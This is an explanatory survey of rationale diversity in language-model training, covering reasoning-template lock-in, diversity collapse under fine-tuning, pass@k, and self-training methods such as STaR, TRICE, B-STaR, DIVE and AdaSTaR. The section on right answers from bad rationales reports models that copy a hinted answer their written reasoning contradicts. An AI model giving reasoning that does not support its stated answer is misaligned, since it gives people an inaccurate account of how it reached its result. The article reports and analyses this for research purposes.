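# Rationale diversity as a defense against reasoning-template lock-in

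## Rationales, reasoning templates and lock-in

Rationale diversity means training a language model on several different explanations of how to solve a problem instead of one. Each explanation is written reasoning that leads from a question to its answer, and researchers call it a rationale, a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. People wrote many of the early rationales. Stronger models now write them by the million, and a model can also learn from rationales it generated itself.

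Writing out the steps greatly improves a model's arithmetic. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with solutions in ordinary prose. A model with 6 billion parameters got 20.6% of the test problems right after training on those solutions, compared with 5.2% when it was trained to output the answer with no intermediate steps.

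But if every solution in a collection of rationales introduces the quantities in the same order and closes with the same sentence, a model trained on it learns that layout along with the arithmetic. A reasoning template is an order of steps, a notation or a set of stock phrases that recurs across problems. Template lock-in occurs when a model keeps producing one template even where another valid approach would work better. The literature has no single name for it, and papers report parts of it as diversity collapse, coverage shrinkage or template collapse. Training on several valid rationales is a proposed defense. How well it could work depends on what differs between the rationales and on what one measures afterwards.

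### Why one text per problem concentrates probability

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes example texts and adjusts the model's weights so that those texts become more probable. Write x for the problem and y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the tokens of the rationale and the answer. The loss on one example is then

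L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})].

Every token counts equally in this sum, so a sixty-token rationale with a one-token answer puts nearly all of the training signal on the exact wording of the reasoning. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem on Chinese classification and reading tasks, where long rationales outweighed the short labels. When the label and rationale losses were computed separately and then added, the paper's smallest model averaged 77.0, compared with 73.4 when trained on labels alone.

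The loss also has no term for other good continuations. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work through a single training step. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the example text continues with the third. The step changes the tokens' scores in the proportions −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. Each alternative loses in proportion to its own probability, and the target collects the total. It makes no difference whether the first token would have begun an equally good solution. Nor does the loss supply a stopping point, since the push continues until the target's probability reaches 1. (Their own training method stops once the target is the most probable token.)

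Now suppose the same problem appears twice in the data, and one text continues with the first token while the other continues with the third. The average push on each token is its share of the examples minus its current probability, here +0.1, −0.3, +0.3 and −0.1. The push is zero when each of these two tokens has probability one half. The simplest argument for the defense is therefore that the SFT loss is compatible with diversity, as long as the data for that problem is diverse.

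This argument covers only problems in the training set, though, and what carries over to new problems has to be tested. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that variety spread across different problems did not stop a model from settling on a few modes of reasoning, but variety within each problem largely did. The result was similar for board games in *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), where SFT on one move per position narrowed the model's choices more than its gain in accuracy required, and training on several optimal moves per position prevented part of the narrowing.

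### Wording, format and strategy

A theatre sells 15 tickets on Monday and 25 on Tuesday, at 8 dollars each. How much money does it take in? Here are four correct rationales.

| Rationale | Text | Intermediate results | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Monday brings in 15 × 8 = 120 dollars. Tuesday brings in 25 × 8 = 200 dollars. The total is 120 + 200 = 320 dollars. | 120, 200 | none |
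| Paraphrase | With 15 tickets at 8 dollars, the first day's takings come to 120. The second day adds 25 times 8, or 200, which makes 320. | 120, 200 | wording |
| Code | `monday = 15 * 8; tuesday = 25 * 8; print(monday + tuesday)` | 120, 200 | format |
| Other method | The theatre sells 15 + 25 = 40 tickets. At 8 dollars each they bring in 40 × 8 = 320 dollars. | 40 | strategy |

Format is the medium of the reasoning, such as prose, equations or program code. Strategy is the method, and two rationales differ in strategy when their intermediate steps differ. The distinction matters when the problem changes. If Tuesday's tickets cost 10 dollars, adding up the tickets first no longer works in any format, but the day-by-day method still gives 120 + 250 = 370, in prose or in code.

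Variety of wording is the easiest of the three to count, but it can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared successive versions of Olmo 3, a family of models with published weights and training data. On story-writing prompts, the version trained to reason at length used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. An index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

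A diverse set of rationales is only useful if the rationales are valid. A rationale is valid when each step follows from the problem and the steps before it, and the last step gives the correct answer. A correct answer alone does not show that a rationale is valid. Someone could multiply the ticket price by itself to get 64, multiply that by 5 for no reason, and still get the correct answer, 320. Cobbe and colleagues labelled generated solutions by their final answers and acknowledged that flawed reasoning would sometimes pass. Shi and colleagues judge each rationale on criteria that include logical coherence and faithfulness to the given text, and treat diversity as a property of the set.

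Checking the steps closes that gap, but it can favor a template. Suppose a teacher writes a rubric (a list of criteria for scoring the steps) from the original solution above, with one point for Monday's takings, one for Tuesday's and one for the total. The solution that adds the tickets first earns one point out of three, and training on such scores would teach the model to avoid it. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe the same fault in automatic scores that compare a program with a reference program. Such scores cannot account for the many programs that do the same job in another way, and wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Written guidance can also narrow the range of rationales a model generates. When Shi and colleagues added human-written examples to the prompt for generating rationales, the results became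 less diverse. Adding explicit criteria for each label made the rationales more thorough and more faithful, but again somewhat less diverse.

### Three observable signs

The most direct sign of lock-in is that a model uses few distinct approaches when given the same problem many times. Researchers can count the distinct answers, sequences of operations or clusters of meaning in its outputs. A low count is not necessarily a fault, because wrong solutions are varied and an accurate model should stop producing them. To separate this effect from lock-in, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct outputs only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the decline in diversity remained. On a set of short Python problems, only 38% remained, so most of the lost variety there was among wrong solutions.

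Another sign is reasoning that barely changes with the problem. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents (models that act over several steps), calls this template collapse. Its test takes a reasoning trace and identifies which of 64 problems the model would most probably have been solving when it produced that trace. If the reasoning has turned into all-purpose phrases, every problem fits equally well, and the test picks the right one at the chance rate of 1 in 64, or 1.56%. A model can fail this test even when its samples look varied, because stock phrases can vary at random regardless of the question.

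Detecting the remaining sign, a failure to switch when the template does not fit, requires problems built for the purpose. For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) edited 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. They made two versions of each problem with edits of similar length, one that left the original method usable and one that made that method fail. One original problem seats ten people at a round table, chooses three at random, and asks how likely they are to be in consecutive seats. There are 10 such trios among 120, so the answer is 1/12. In the altered version, the three present in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must now be in the middle, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the new condition as equivalent to the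 old one and answered 1/12.

OpenAI's o1-mini scored 95.0% on edited problems where the original method still worked and 78.5% on those where it didn't. Part of the gap arises because the second group also requires harder mathematics. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors per model and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized methods or assumptions. The sample is small, and the models date from 2024.

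Newer models still fail this way, at least when they answer quickly. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so nothing needs explaining. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. A hundred adults showed the opposite pattern, averaging 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. When the models got an altered riddle wrong, nine times in ten they had invented a trick. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse it did on the altered version. All the models answered without extended reasoning and gave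 one sentence of explanation, so the study tests only the first approach a model produces, not whether longer reasoning would correct it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did switch to the literal reading in most cases.

Lock-in also affects models built for long reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes these models overriding the stated conditions of a simple problem and substituting a more complex, familiar problem, for instance by assuming two cards when the question did not call for them.

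These studies of switching show that models misapply familiar methods, but none of them varied the rationales in training. Uniform rationales are one possible cause among several. Another is that the riddles were widespread on the internet. Testing whether uniform rationales are the cause requires changing the rationales while holding the rest of the training fixed.

### Competence and exploration

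Such an experiment can look for two benefits, transferable competence and exploration. Transferable competence is the ability to get the right answer on problems unlike those in training, usually in one attempt. Exploration is the ability to reach a right answer by trying something else when the first attempt fails. Exploration matters wherever a checker can pick out a correct attempt from many, and in reinforcement learning, which can only reward solutions the model produces.

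*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which the model that scores higher on a single attempt does worse over many attempts. On a test with two problems, one model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 50% however often it tries. Another model solves each problem with probability 0.1 per attempt. Its expected score is 10% after one attempt, passes the first model's at the seventh (52%), and approaches 100% with further attempts.

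The usual measure of exploration is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. Coverage is the share of problems that a model can solve within many attempts, which is pass@k at large k. To estimate pass@k, Chen, Tworek and colleagues draw n samples, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples and 56 ways to choose five wrong ones. That gives 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. The tempting shortcut is to take the measured success rate of 0.2 and compute 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. The shortcut is biased, and on average it comes out too low. The estimate also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model produces less probable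 tokens. For one of the models in that study the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Pass@k counts the problems a model solves but does not count the strategies it uses to solve them. On the theatre problem, a model that always adds the tickets first gets the same full marks as a model that knows both methods. At large k, pass@k does detect the practical harm of lock-in, which is that a model fails some problems on every attempt because it uses the same strategy every time.

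That problem can worsen while ordinary accuracy improves. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on MATH for four epochs (passes over the data). Pass@1 rose from 4.4% after the first epoch to 7.4% after the fourth, while pass@256 fell from 65.2% to 44.5%. The model gave answers without any reasoning, so these results show growing overconfidence in particular answers rather than a narrowing of rationales.

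### Diversity collapse during fine-tuning

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this pattern with rationales in 2021. The share of GSM8K problems that their model solved at least once in 100 attempts peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped, so they stopped training after two epochs when they needed varied solutions.

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models, chiefly Google's Gemma-2-2B, for ten epochs on 30,000 examples derived from GSM8K and MATH. At successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), they sampled 100 traces for each GSM8K test problem and measured three kinds of diversity. Answer diversity is the fraction of distinct final answers. Operation diversity is the fraction of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. In the theatre problem, the original solution and its paraphrase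 count as one sequence, and the solution that adds the tickets first counts as another. Operation diversity is an imperfect measure of strategy, because the original solution would also count as a different sequence if it handled Tuesday before Monday. Semantic diversity is based on the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the traces' text.

All three fell steadily during fine-tuning, until the model placed most of its probability on a single trace per problem. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then declined. The training questions were rephrasings, so rewording the questions did not prevent the collapse. There was no comparison run on the unaltered questions, so it is unclear whether rewording slowed it.

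Accuracy and coverage can diverge like this because of how success is distributed across problems. Two models can both have a pass@1 of 70% but differ in coverage. If the first solves every problem with probability 0.7, ten attempts almost guarantee success on each. If the second always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest, it stays at 70% after ten attempts. Dang and colleagues observed a drift toward the second case, with success rates on individual problems moving to 0 or 1. They give an upper bound on average pass@k of 1 − (b² + v)^(k/2), where b is the average error rate and v is the variance of the success rate across problems. Longer SFT lowers b and raises v. The bound is loose at large k (for the second model at ten attempts, it is 99.8%, while the actual rate is 70%), so it indicates the direction of the effect better than its size.

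Dang and colleagues' remedy does not change the training data. It averages the weights of the checkpoint after the first epoch with those of a late checkpoint, in equal parts. The averaged model kept or improved on the late checkpoint's pass@1 and recovered nearly all of the lost pass@k. Raising the sampling temperature could not match this, because it increased errors along with variety. When a majority vote or a separate scoring model chose among samples on MATH problems, the averaged model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint. It was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data. However, the remedy can only bring back variety that an earlier checkpoint still had, and they leave its limits at larger scale to future work.

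The size of the effect also varies with the data. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on OpenThoughts-114K, a broad set of mathematics, science and coding questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, its answers became less diverse. Its pass@k on a test of 30 competition problems rose more slowly but never fell.

Reinforcement learning after SFT may not repair the damage. Dang and colleagues analyze a simplified case in which a learner chooses repeatedly among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Under two standard algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, the learner ends up with a single good strategy, because whichever one happens to earn reward early becomes more probable and so earns reward more often. They prove that, under REINFORCE, a penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves the initial proportions among the good strategies but never evens them out. In this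 analysis, reinforcement learning can't increase the variety present when it starts.

Real training is more complicated than that. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer. It also finds that coverage falls as pass@1 rises, but attributes most of the decline to continued training on problems the model can already solve. Updating the model only on problems it had not yet solved raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks.

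SFT on far more data can also narrow a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity during SFT on about 2.3 million traces from two teacher models. The general-purpose version started from that narrowed checkpoint, trained on data from more sources, and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity. These figures describe only final answers, because the reasoning traces were removed before measurement. The second dataset also left out the reasoning, among other differences from the first, so the comparison doesn't show that the additional sources alone caused the recovery.

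## STaR: a model trained on explanations it writes itself

Olmo 3 learned to reason from the traces of two teacher models, but a model can also write its own training rationales. It then needs no teacher, and because it can attempt a problem any number of times, it could be an easy source of many different solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, the Self-Taught Reasoner. The method needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only about ten worked examples with rationales. It is still in use. *AdaSTaR* (Koh, Oh and colleagues, 2025) names DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 as reasoning models whose training includes a STaR stage.

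The original version of STaR stores at most one rationale per problem, so it tests self-generated rationales but not necessarily diverse ones. Several later variants try to generate more varied rationales with the same loop.

### One round of the loop

Each round starts with few-shot generation, in which the prompt contains the worked examples and a new question, and the model writes a rationale and an answer. It decodes greedily, taking the most probable token at every position, so each question yields one rationale. A filter then discards every rationale whose answer doesn't match the known one, but nothing checks the reasoning steps.

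The loop would stall with only these steps, because the model gets no training signal from problems it fails. STaR therefore adds a step that Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization, in which the model retries each failed question with the correct answer as a hint. In one example, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, and the hint is the word "CORRECT" beside the option "grocery cart". Working backward from a known answer is easier than finding one. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, STaR adds it to the training set without the hint, as though the model had produced it unaided.

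Each round ends with fine-tuning on both groups of rationales. Fine-tuning always starts from the original pretrained model, to limit overfitting, and the resulting model writes the rationales for the next round. The rounds continue until accuracy stops improving.

The worked examples also set a template. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, the examples open with a sentence about what the answer must or should be, add a relevant fact, and close with "Therefore, the answer is". The trained model's rationales have much the same structure. Keeping the worked examples in the prompt during later rounds seemed to greatly reduce drift from the original style. Zelikman and colleagues leave this choice to users, who can keep the examples for a consistent style or drop them to speed up training and perhaps make the model less constrained by the quality of the first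 rationales.

### What it achieved in 2022

The base model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, it scored 36.6% when prompted with rationales and 60.0% after training on answers alone. STaR reached 68.8% without the hint step and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times larger that was trained on answers alone. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 5.8% after training on answers alone, 10.1% after STaR without hints, and 10.7% after STaR with hints. These scores were very low even by the following year's standards, but STaR nearly doubled the result of training on answers alone while using little more than a quarter of the training problems.

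The hint step made the most difference in addition. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round of training. Without hints, the model did poorly on longer sums until it had mastered the shorter ones. After 16 rounds, STaR averaged 89.5% on sums of one to five digits, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written steps. In another run that added longer sums late in training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, although it had not been trained on sums of those lengths.

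That last result is evidence of transferable competence. The experiments provide much less evidence about exploration, because they score a single attempt. The one indirect measurement comes from GSM8K training problems, where the model's solution used the same number of calculations as the human solution only 53 to 57% of the time. When the two differed, the model usually used fewer. Sometimes it had skipped steps, but occasionally it had found another method, and in one case it ignored redundant information and solved a seven-step problem in one step.

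### The rationale as a hidden variable

A dataset of questions and answers leaves out the reasoning between them. One can treat the missing rationale as a hidden variable z. The probability that a model answers question x with y is then a sum over all the rationales it might write:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) p(y | x, z).

Suppose on the theatre problem a model writes the day-by-day solution with probability 0.3, the solution that adds the tickets first with probability 0.1, and a wrong solution with probability 0.6. It answers 320 with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4.

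Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, train a model to maximize the average logarithm of this sum. If the rationale determines the answer, the gradient for one problem is

∇ log p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) ∇ log p(z | x).

The weight p(z | x, y) is the probability that the model wrote z, given that its answer was right. In the example it is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 for the day-by-day solution, 0.25 for the tickets-first solution and zero for the wrong one. The gradient therefore weights each rationale that reaches the right answer in proportion to how probable it already is.

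We can see how this differs from STaR by treating the three solutions like the tokens in the earlier SFT example, where the push on each option is its share of the training data minus its current probability.

| Solution | Current probability | Push under the full sum | Push when training only on the most probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day by day | 0.3 | +0.45 | +0.7 |
| Tickets first | 0.1 | +0.15 | −0.1 |
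| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Training on the full sum raises the probability of both correct solutions. Greedy decoding roughly amounts to picking the most probable correct solution, and training on that one alone lowers the probability of the other. Training on the full sum stops changing the model once all the probability is on correct solutions, even if they share it 70 to 30, while training on a single solution continues until that solution has probability 1.

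However, maximizing the sum doesn't create variety, because a model that always uses one correct method gets the same score as a model that uses both. During training, the probability of the more likely solution also rises more, so its lead grows. Unlike SFT on one text, the objective allows a model to keep several strategies, but it doesn't restore a strategy that has become rare.

STaR also departs from the objective by approximately maximizing the expected number of correct answers instead of the log probability of a correct answer. Since ∇p = p ∇ log p, this multiplies each problem's gradient by the model's current chance of solving it. Relative to the log objective, a problem the model solves 10% of the time gets one ninth the weight of one it solves 90% of the time. The hint step counteracts this by supplying rationales for problems the model fails. These rationales roughly approximate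 samples from p(z | x, y), but training doesn't adjust for how unlikely the model would have been to write them without the hint.

### Greedy decoding and memorized rationales

Phan and colleagues argue that STaR's greedy decoding reduces the diversity of its rationales. They also argue that each round trains for so many steps on a fixed set of rationales that the model memorizes them, and greedy decoding then reproduces the same texts at the start of the next round. In their own runs of STaR, the final training loss per rationale was below 0.01 on 19 of 27 tasks. A loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 99% of reproducing a stored rationale word for word.

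Their alternative, TRICE, keeps one correct rationale per problem in a memory. Each time a problem comes up, the current model samples a new rationale at temperature 1, which replaces the stored one only if its answer is right. Training then takes a single step on the stored rationale, so the wording the model trains on keeps changing. A refinement also lowers the probability of wrong attempts and gives correct ones less weight as accuracy improves. When the model is right 90% of the time, a newly sampled correct rationale gets only a tenth of its normal weight, so training has little further effect on problems the model already solves.

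Phan and colleagues compared the methods on a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, using GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly multiple-choice reasoning tasks. "Majority vote" is the accuracy of the most common answer among 40 samples.

| Training method | What the model trains on | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K | GSM8K, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One greedy rationale per problem, reused for many steps | 62.0% | 53.5% | 60.1% |
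| Rejection sampling | The correct rationales among four new samples | 64.6% | 77.9% | 87.0% |
| TRICE | The latest correct sample, with wrong samples pushed down | 72.8% | 74.7% | 82.3% |
| Human rationales | The solutions supplied with GSM8K | not tested | 58.6% | 73.8% |
| Answers only | No rationales | 70.4% | 19.4% | not tested |

TRICE beat STaR by wide margins on both benchmarks. It also found a correct rationale for 98.8% of the GSM8K training problems, compared with STaR's 80.2%. Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE also outperforms rejection sampling, but rejection sampling did better on GSM8K, even when TRICE started from human-written examples (77.7%). On both benchmarks, the two methods that sample new rationales throughout training beat STaR, which reuses a greedily decoded set.

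Diversity may not have caused the gain, because TRICE differs from STaR in its sampling, in how often it replaces rationales and in the weight it gives to hard problems, and the comparison changes all three at once. The STaR baseline was also an adaptation that tuned a set of vectors placed before the prompt instead of the model's weights, and most of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training examples, which makes memorization more likely. Phan and colleagues did not measure how varied the trained models' rationales were, but the voting results offer a hint, because a vote can only change the result if the samples disagree. On BIG-Bench Hard, voting added 0.1 points to STaR and 0.3 to TRICE, so TRICE's samples seem to have agreed on their answers almost as often as STaR's did.

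The score for human rationales is surprisingly low. Phan and colleagues suggest that the SFT loss weights style more than substance because most of its signal is on exact wording. A model's own rationales are already in its own style, which may give self-generated data an advantage unrelated to diversity.

### Measuring exploration from round to round

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) did track variety during self-training. They ran nine rounds with Mistral-7B on MATH, while earlier work had typically stopped after three to five. In each round, the model sampled 32 solutions per problem and continued training from its latest weights. One of their measures is the proportion of distinct equations among the correct solutions. Another, Pass@K-S, extends pass@k by requiring at least S different correct solutions among K samples, though they need not differ in strategy.

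When the filter checked only the final answer, the proportion of distinct equations fell steeply, while Pass@K-S rose at first and then declined. In the main comparison, with 64 samples per problem, a model trained this way reached 23.0% pass@1 on MATH, compared with 17.0% after SFT on the human solutions. Its pass@32 was lower, at 57.2% compared with 60.8% for the SFT model. Still, it found at least four different correct solutions in 32 attempts on 38.2% of problems, up from 31.2%. So the model had become more reliable on problems it could solve but no longer solved some others. Dang and colleagues found the same drift in ordinary fine-tuning.

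Variety held up better when Zeng and colleagues added a process reward model, a second model that scores each step. They suggest that filtering by answer alone favors similar reasoning paths, while step scores select good paths of several kinds. But the combined filter is also looser than the answer check, which may itself have preserved some of the variety. A solution gets 1 point for a correct answer plus the score of its weakest step, which ranges from −1 to 1, and it passes if the total is above 0. Nearly every solution with a correct answer therefore passes, as does any solution with a wrong answer if all its steps score above 0.

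B-STaR, the method they built on these measurements, adjusts two settings every round: the sampling temperature and the reward threshold. It picks the pair with the highest average balance score on a small set of problems (600 in the MATH experiments). For one problem the score is

min(n′/n*, 1) × n′/n,

where n is the number of solutions that pass the filter, n′ is the number of unique correct ones among them, and n* is a target number per problem, which was 6 in the mathematics runs. Two selected solutions that are both correct score 2/6 × 1, or 0.33. Selecting all of 64 samples, 16 of them correct and unique, scores 1 × 16/64, or 0.25. Selecting eight with seven unique correct ones scores 0.875. The score thus rewards having enough different correct solutions, and it penalizes both errors and duplicates.

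The method set the sampling temperature to 0.5 in the first round, raised it to 1.1 by the fifth, and kept it near that value. The threshold dropped from 0 to −0.1 after the first round. The weak early model could answer correctly only at a low temperature, but as it improved, it needed more randomness to avoid repeating itself.

B-STaR improved both competence and coverage on math and programming problems. It scored 27.8% on MATH and 53.8% on GSM8K, while the same continuous training with step scores but fixed settings scored 23.2% and 46.8%. Pass@32 on MATH rose from 62.6% to 67.2%. On APPS, a set of programming problems, the reward was whether the program passed its tests, so only the temperature varied. Pass@1 rose from 17.3% to 19.6% there, and pass@32 rose from 45.8% to 49.3%.

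The changing schedule also mattered. Using the late settings of 1.1 and −0.1 from the start gave 18.2% on MATH, worse than the default, and no fixed pair in a grid search matched B-STaR. The advantage was smaller on a stronger base model, Llama-3.1-8B, where B-STaR led the best competing method by 1.0 point on MATH and 1.4 on GSM8K.

### Varied rationales and balanced problems

B-STaR encourages variety through how the model samples, while *DIVE* (Qin, Liu and Liu, 2025) compares the rationales for each problem and chooses those that differ most. It samples 10 or 50 solutions per problem in each round and pools them with the solutions from all earlier rounds. It then removes outliers, because choosing purely for diversity hurt accuracy, probably by selecting strange, low-quality solutions. From the rest, it picks one solution at random and repeatedly adds whichever one most increases the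 diversity of the selection, up to five correct and five incorrect solutions. The model is trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution from this selection, which raises the probability of the correct solution relative to the incorrect one.

In the standard version of this loop, diversity fell over six rounds with Mistral-7B, and it fell faster when the model drew more samples. With 50 samples, DIVE raised the index of distinct word sequences among correct GSM8K solutions from 0.309 to 0.448, and the index of difference in meaning from 0.106 to 0.152. It also produced more distinct chains of equations, so the added variety went beyond wording. DIVE draws on a pool of old solutions. A run that instead drew more samples each round used 210 per problem, compared with DIVE's 60, and still ended up less diverse, which suggests that variety lost early is hard to get back.

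This extra variety did not help the model solve more problems. Accuracy on one attempt at GSM8K went from 71.8% to 72.2%, and the share of problems solved within 50 attempts went from 97.5% to 97.2%. GSM8K left almost no room for improvement at 50 attempts. MATH did leave room, but the share there fell from 60.6% to 58.6%. In the smaller run, with 10 samples per round, coverage on MATH rose from 58.0% to 61.0%, but keeping the pool without selecting for diversity gave the same 61.0%, with solutions no more varied than the baseline's. DIVE is therefore the clearest case here of increasing the diversity of rationales per problem without a clear gain in competence or coverage. Since pass@k doesn't count strategies, it may not reflect some of the added variety.

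AdaSTaR changes which problems the model trains on, not the rationales for each problem. STaR trains the model only on problems it solves, so it keeps training on the easy ones. On a set of science questions, Koh and colleagues found that over ten rounds the model trained on hard questions once or twice and on easy ones 10 to 13 times. Averaged over six datasets, 91.2% of the problems in the most-trained quarter were still in that quarter three rounds later.

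AdaSTaR queues problems so that those the model attempted longest ago come first, and breaks ties in favor of those with the lowest success rate. A second rule stops hard problems from dominating while the model is weak. If training accuracy is α, only a fraction α² of the problems just attempted get updated records and move toward the back of the queue, which is 25% of them at 50% accuracy and 81% at 90% accuracy. The rest, including easy ones, stay near the front. AdaSTaR had the best accuracy on all six benchmarks and used on average 58.6% less training compute than the most accurate competing method.

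Koh and colleagues describe the first rule as sampling "for diversity", but this is diversity of problems, not of rationales. A training set can include every problem equally often even if all its explanations follow one template. It can also contain six strategies for the theatre problem and no rationales for the problems the model finds hard. AdaSTaR's gains are therefore not evidence that varied rationales help.

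The two kinds of balance may still be connected. Qin and colleagues found that correct solutions to the easiest problems lost 43.8% of their diversity during self-training, compared with 19.7% for the hardest. If the easiest problems also get the most repetitions, training on them less often should slow the loss of diversity. This fits the 2026 study of overtraining in RLVR, which attributed most of the loss of coverage to continued training on solved problems.

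### Right answers from bad rationales

All these methods choose which rationales to keep mainly by the final answer, so some bad ones get through. One CommonsenseQA question says a squirrel ran up to its home and asks where the small dog is likely to be barking up. Zelikman and colleagues print a rationale that goes from the observation that squirrels are not small dogs to the conclusion that the answer is a tree, and it passes because that answer is correct.

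The hint step adds another form of the problem, because a model that can see the answer may just copy it. In one STaR experiment, a model that had seen hints during training was asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France. It reasoned that people wait for flights at airports and then answered "train station", which was the marked option. Phan and colleagues saw the same problem when they trained a separate model to write rationales with the answer in view. On a question about a renovated house, the model calculated a loss of 10,000 dollars and then wrote the correct profit of 70,000 underneath. Giving the answer in the prompt also slowed TRICE and worsened its results on GSM8K, and Koh and colleagues switched hints off for mathematics because hints lowered performance. Hints helped a lot with addition in 2022, but they have not worked as well on word problems.

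How much bad reasoning gets through depends on how easy it is to guess. Suppose a fraction s of the model's rationales are sound and always give the right answer, and the rest are unsound and hit the right answer with probability g. Among the rationales that pass the filter, the unsound share is

(1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g).

With s = 0.4, this is about 1.5% if a guess is right one time in a hundred, 23% for a question with five options, and 43% for a true-or-false question. Consistent with this pattern, Phan and colleagues saw right answers for wrong reasons much less often on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number, than on the multiple-choice tasks.

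*Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (Poesia, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) tested the true-or-false case on PrOntoQA, which gives a list of assumptions, such as "every dog is a mammal" and "Sam is a dog", and asks whether a statement is true. Some versions use invented words or contradict common sense, so background knowledge doesn't help. The paper's tool, LogicGuide, has the model translate the assumptions into formal logic. Each time the model is about to draw a conclusion, a theorem-proving program lists the inferences that are valid at that point. The model must choose one from the list, then restate it in ordinary English.

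Plain STaR failed to improve LLaMA 13B on these problems, but accuracy rose by up to 17% when the training set contained only rationales certified by LogicGuide. GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on its own certified solutions, also improved on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions from standardized exams, without using LogicGuide during the test. LogicGuide certifies only the inferences, so the model can still mistranslate an assumption, but Poesia and colleagues found that guided models formally derived a wrong answer in just 1.6% of solutions. The certified rationales all list the formal assumptions first, then the goal, then formal steps paired with English ones. In this case, training on valid steps in a uniform template produced skills that transferred, while training on freely written rationales of uncertain validity did not.

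### Whether more samples admit more invalid rationales

Diversifying the rationales for a problem usually means sampling more of them, and the effect on validity depends on which ones are kept. Suppose a model always solves half of a set of five-option questions soundly and can only guess on the other half. With one attempt per question, the filter passes all of the first half and a fifth of the second, so about 17% of the rationales it keeps are unsound. With ten attempts per question and every correct one kept, the unsound share is still about 17%. But if training keeps one correct rationale per question, as a balanced dataset would, the share rises to 47%, because ten guesses will include the right answer on 89% of the questions the model can't solve. Each sampled rationale is as likely to be sound as before, but the extra sampling adds problems whose only "correct" rationales are lucky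 guesses.

Koh and colleagues found that favoring harder problems raised the number of flawed rationales with correct answers by 9% on average over four datasets. GPT-4o judged the rationales, using samples of 100 that had been kept. For this reason, they mix in easier problems while the model is weak.

Raising the temperature also makes each rationale more error-prone. Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using hints, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those trained by the greedy loop without hints. The written steps degenerated until they were meaningless, and the model stopped improving. Phan and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and found bad rationales behind some correct answers, but performance on most tasks still improved. They think their stronger base model may explain the difference, because it wrote good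 rationales more often from the start. B-STaR's schedule, which uses a low temperature in the first round and higher ones later, also suggests that a model can usefully learn from more variety as it becomes more accurate.

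## Several explanations per problem under a fixed training budget

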